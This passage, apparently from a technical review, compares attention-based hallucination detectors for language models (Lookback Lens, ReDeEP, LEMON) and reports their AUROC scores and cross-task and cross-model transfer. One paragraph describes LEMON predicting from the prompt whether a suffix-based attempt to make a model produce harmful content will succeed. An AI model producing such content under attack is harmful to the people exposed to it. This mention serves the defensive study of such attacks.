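If a head gives 100 document tokens a total weight of 0.8 and 20 new tokens a total of 0.2, the averages per token are 0.008 and 0.010. The ratio is the document average divided by the sum of the two averages, or 0.44. So a head can put most of its attention on the document and still have a ratio below one half. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, each with its own ratio at each step. A logistic regression uses each head's average ratio over a stretch of text to estimate whether the stretch is accurate. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and agreed with human judges on 97% of a sample of 70 summaries.

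Chuang and colleagues trained the detector on one task, either summarization or question answering, and tested it on the other. They compared it with a classifier that uses the model's hidden states (its internal vectors). The performance lost in transfer should be measured as the gap between a detector trained on the other task and one trained on the test task, as in Rai and colleagues' circuit tests.

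| Detector | Tested on | AUROC, trained on the same task | AUROC, trained on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, marked passages | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| Attention, marked passages | Answers | 0.912 | 0.820 |
| Attention, eight-token windows | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Attention, eight-token windows | Answers | 0.871 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, marked passages | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.836 |
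| Hidden states, marked passages | Answers | 0.914 | 0.847 |
| Hidden states, eight-token windows | Summaries | 0.952 | 0.577 |
| Hidden states, eight-token windows | Answers | 0.973 | 0.588 |

The marked passages are the easier case, because the annotator has already separated accurate from inaccurate text. On these, the hidden-state classifier in the table transferred to answers slightly better than the attention detector did. The windows are more realistic, because a detector in use has to work through whatever the model writes. On windows, the attention detector lost about 0.20 but still beat the hidden-state classifier, which fell close to chance.

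The detector was also less accurate when applied to a model it wasn't trained on. Llama-2-13B-Chat has 1,600 heads, more than the 7B model, so Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear map from its ratios to those of the 7B model. On marked passages in answers, a detector trained on the 13B model scored 0.933, while the one trained on the 7B model scored 0.806.

They then used the detector to improve the model's summaries. At each step the model wrote eight candidate continuations, and the detector picked one. The share of accurate summaries on a new dataset rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The prediction is therefore useful in practice, but this result doesn't show that low attention to the document causes hallucination, because the procedure chooses between finished candidates without changing how any head attends.

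The detection tests in *Lookback Lens* left out the cheapest rival, the model's own confidence in its words.

#### A shortcut through the type of task

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined a later detector, ReDeEP, in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. ReDeEP combines how much certain heads attend to the document with how much the feed-forward layers change the model's prediction. On RAGTruth, a collection of human-labeled model outputs, it had an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama-2-7B.

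RAGTruth covers three tasks, and this model hallucinated in 86% of texts written from structured data, 52% of answers and 46% of summaries. A rule that flags every text written from structured data, and nothing else, scores 0.71. Within the three tasks, ReDeEP scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 respectively. Its pooled score is higher because most of it comes from comparing texts from different tasks, where recognising the task is enough to raise the score.

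ReDeEP's results also depend on the dataset, because users tune its settings on labelled data. For Llama-3-8B on the Dolly dataset, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. For Llama-2-7B, moving from RAGTruth to the question-answering dataset SQuAD lowered its score to 0.52. Linear probes on the model's activations did no better, scoring 0.51.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with a simple linear probe and with a rule based on the type of input. They also recommend always tuning on one dataset and testing on another. They tested a handful of methods, so their title is broader than their evidence, but it is a fair warning about pooled scores.

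#### New models and new datasets

The strongest result for attention so far comes from Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*. They start from a problem that Chuang and colleagues met between the 7B and 13B models, where the same position in the network does different things in different models. For one hallucinated token, they compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B at all 1,024 combinations of layer and head and found a correlation of 0.04.

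LEMON treats the text as a network in which tokens are the nodes and attention weights are the links, instead of matching heads one by one. It applies the same computation to weights from every head, so reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change its output. The researchers trained it on RAGTruth outputs from five models and tested it on a sixth, using each of the six as the test model in turn. They calculated AUROC separately for each of the three tasks and averaged the results instead of pooling the tasks, which avoids the shortcut in ReDeEP's score.

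| Detector, tested on a model it was not fitted to | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability, without training | 0.598 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios after matching heads across models | 0.571 |
| LEMON using only token probabilities | 0.645 |
| LEMON using only attention | 0.656 |
| LEMON using both | 0.694 |

The older attention detector did worse than token probability, even after the researchers matched the heads. LEMON beat token probability by about 0.10, but the last three rows show that only part of this gain came from attention. Training a detector on the sequence of probabilities, without any attention weights, raised the score to 0.645, and adding attention raised it by another 0.05. Attention patterns therefore had some incremental value here, unlike in the gene-silencing study.

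Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested LEMON on two new datasets and ten new sets of model outputs at once. The task changed too, because the questions came without a supplied document. LEMON averaged 0.677 and token probability 0.538. LEMON did better in nine of the ten comparisons, but each used no more than 100 examples. The published comparison doesn't include the version of LEMON trained on probabilities alone, so it is unclear how much of this larger gap comes from attention.

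In a separate test, LEMON read only the prompt and predicted whether an attempt to make the model produce harmful content would succeed. It scored 0.650 on unseen models. The average attention from the last prompt token to the instructions, which requires no training to compute, scored 0.585. All the attacks used the same suffix, so the test doesn't show whether LEMON can recognise a new kind of attack.

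Attention-based detectors also transfer to some extent between datasets in models that describe images. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) moves a detector between two datasets, POPE and VOC, in both directions and on two models. The detector scored between 0.748 and 0.867, compared with 0.659 to 0.789 for an earlier detector. That comparison doesn't include output confidence, which takes less compute to measure, so it doesn't show whether attention adds anything to that signal.

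An AUROC of 0.69 or 0.68 is enough to decide which answers a person should check first. It is well below the 0.86 that Huang and colleagues got with counterfactual simulation, but they worked with short answers, one model and a known algorithm for each task, while LEMON has to find errors in free text from models it has never processed.

### Why non-causal patterns can predict too

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal how it will behave. This seems to conflict with the results from the bracket and question-formation models, where attention patterns predicted a model's rule even when flattening them did no harm. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, an earlier workshop paper on the bracket task, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) present their result as a challenge to the view that explanations must rest on causal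 interventions.

The measurements are compatible because Li and colleagues ranked models, while Huang and colleagues ranked the answers of a single model. Having a head like 5.3 may predict which models handle "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, but within any one model it is the same for every sentence, so it ranks that model's answers no better than chance. The price direction in Llama gives each prompt its own score, but it doesn't rank Llama against other models.

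Another difference is that Li and colleagues measured each model's attention on familiar strings, so a change of inputs could not distort the measurement, while Huang and colleagues had to measure their features on the shifted prompts. A lira sign can alter the vector at the last token in ways unrelated to whether the answer is right, and a probe fitted to dollar prompts will then give a wrong reading. A direction that encodes the price check is more reliable, as long as the model still uses it to produce the answer.

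The two studies also used different baselines, and neither tested the other's features. Li and colleagues compared their features with training settings and general attention statistics, while Huang and colleagues compared theirs with confidence and ordinary probes. Causal features can predict better than others without the others failing. The conventional probe still averaged 0.714 after the shifts, and confidence predicted best on the longer Harry Potter passages. The word "only" in Huang and colleagues' conclusion therefore overstates their results.

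*Lookback Lens* and LEMON both use every head, so they don't show whether causal selection would also improve detectors built on attention. A researcher could choose 50 heads by patching on one dataset, train a detector on their lookback ratios, and compare it on a second dataset with detectors that use 50 random heads from the same layers. If the chosen heads transferred better, Huang and colleagues' finding would extend to attention patterns.
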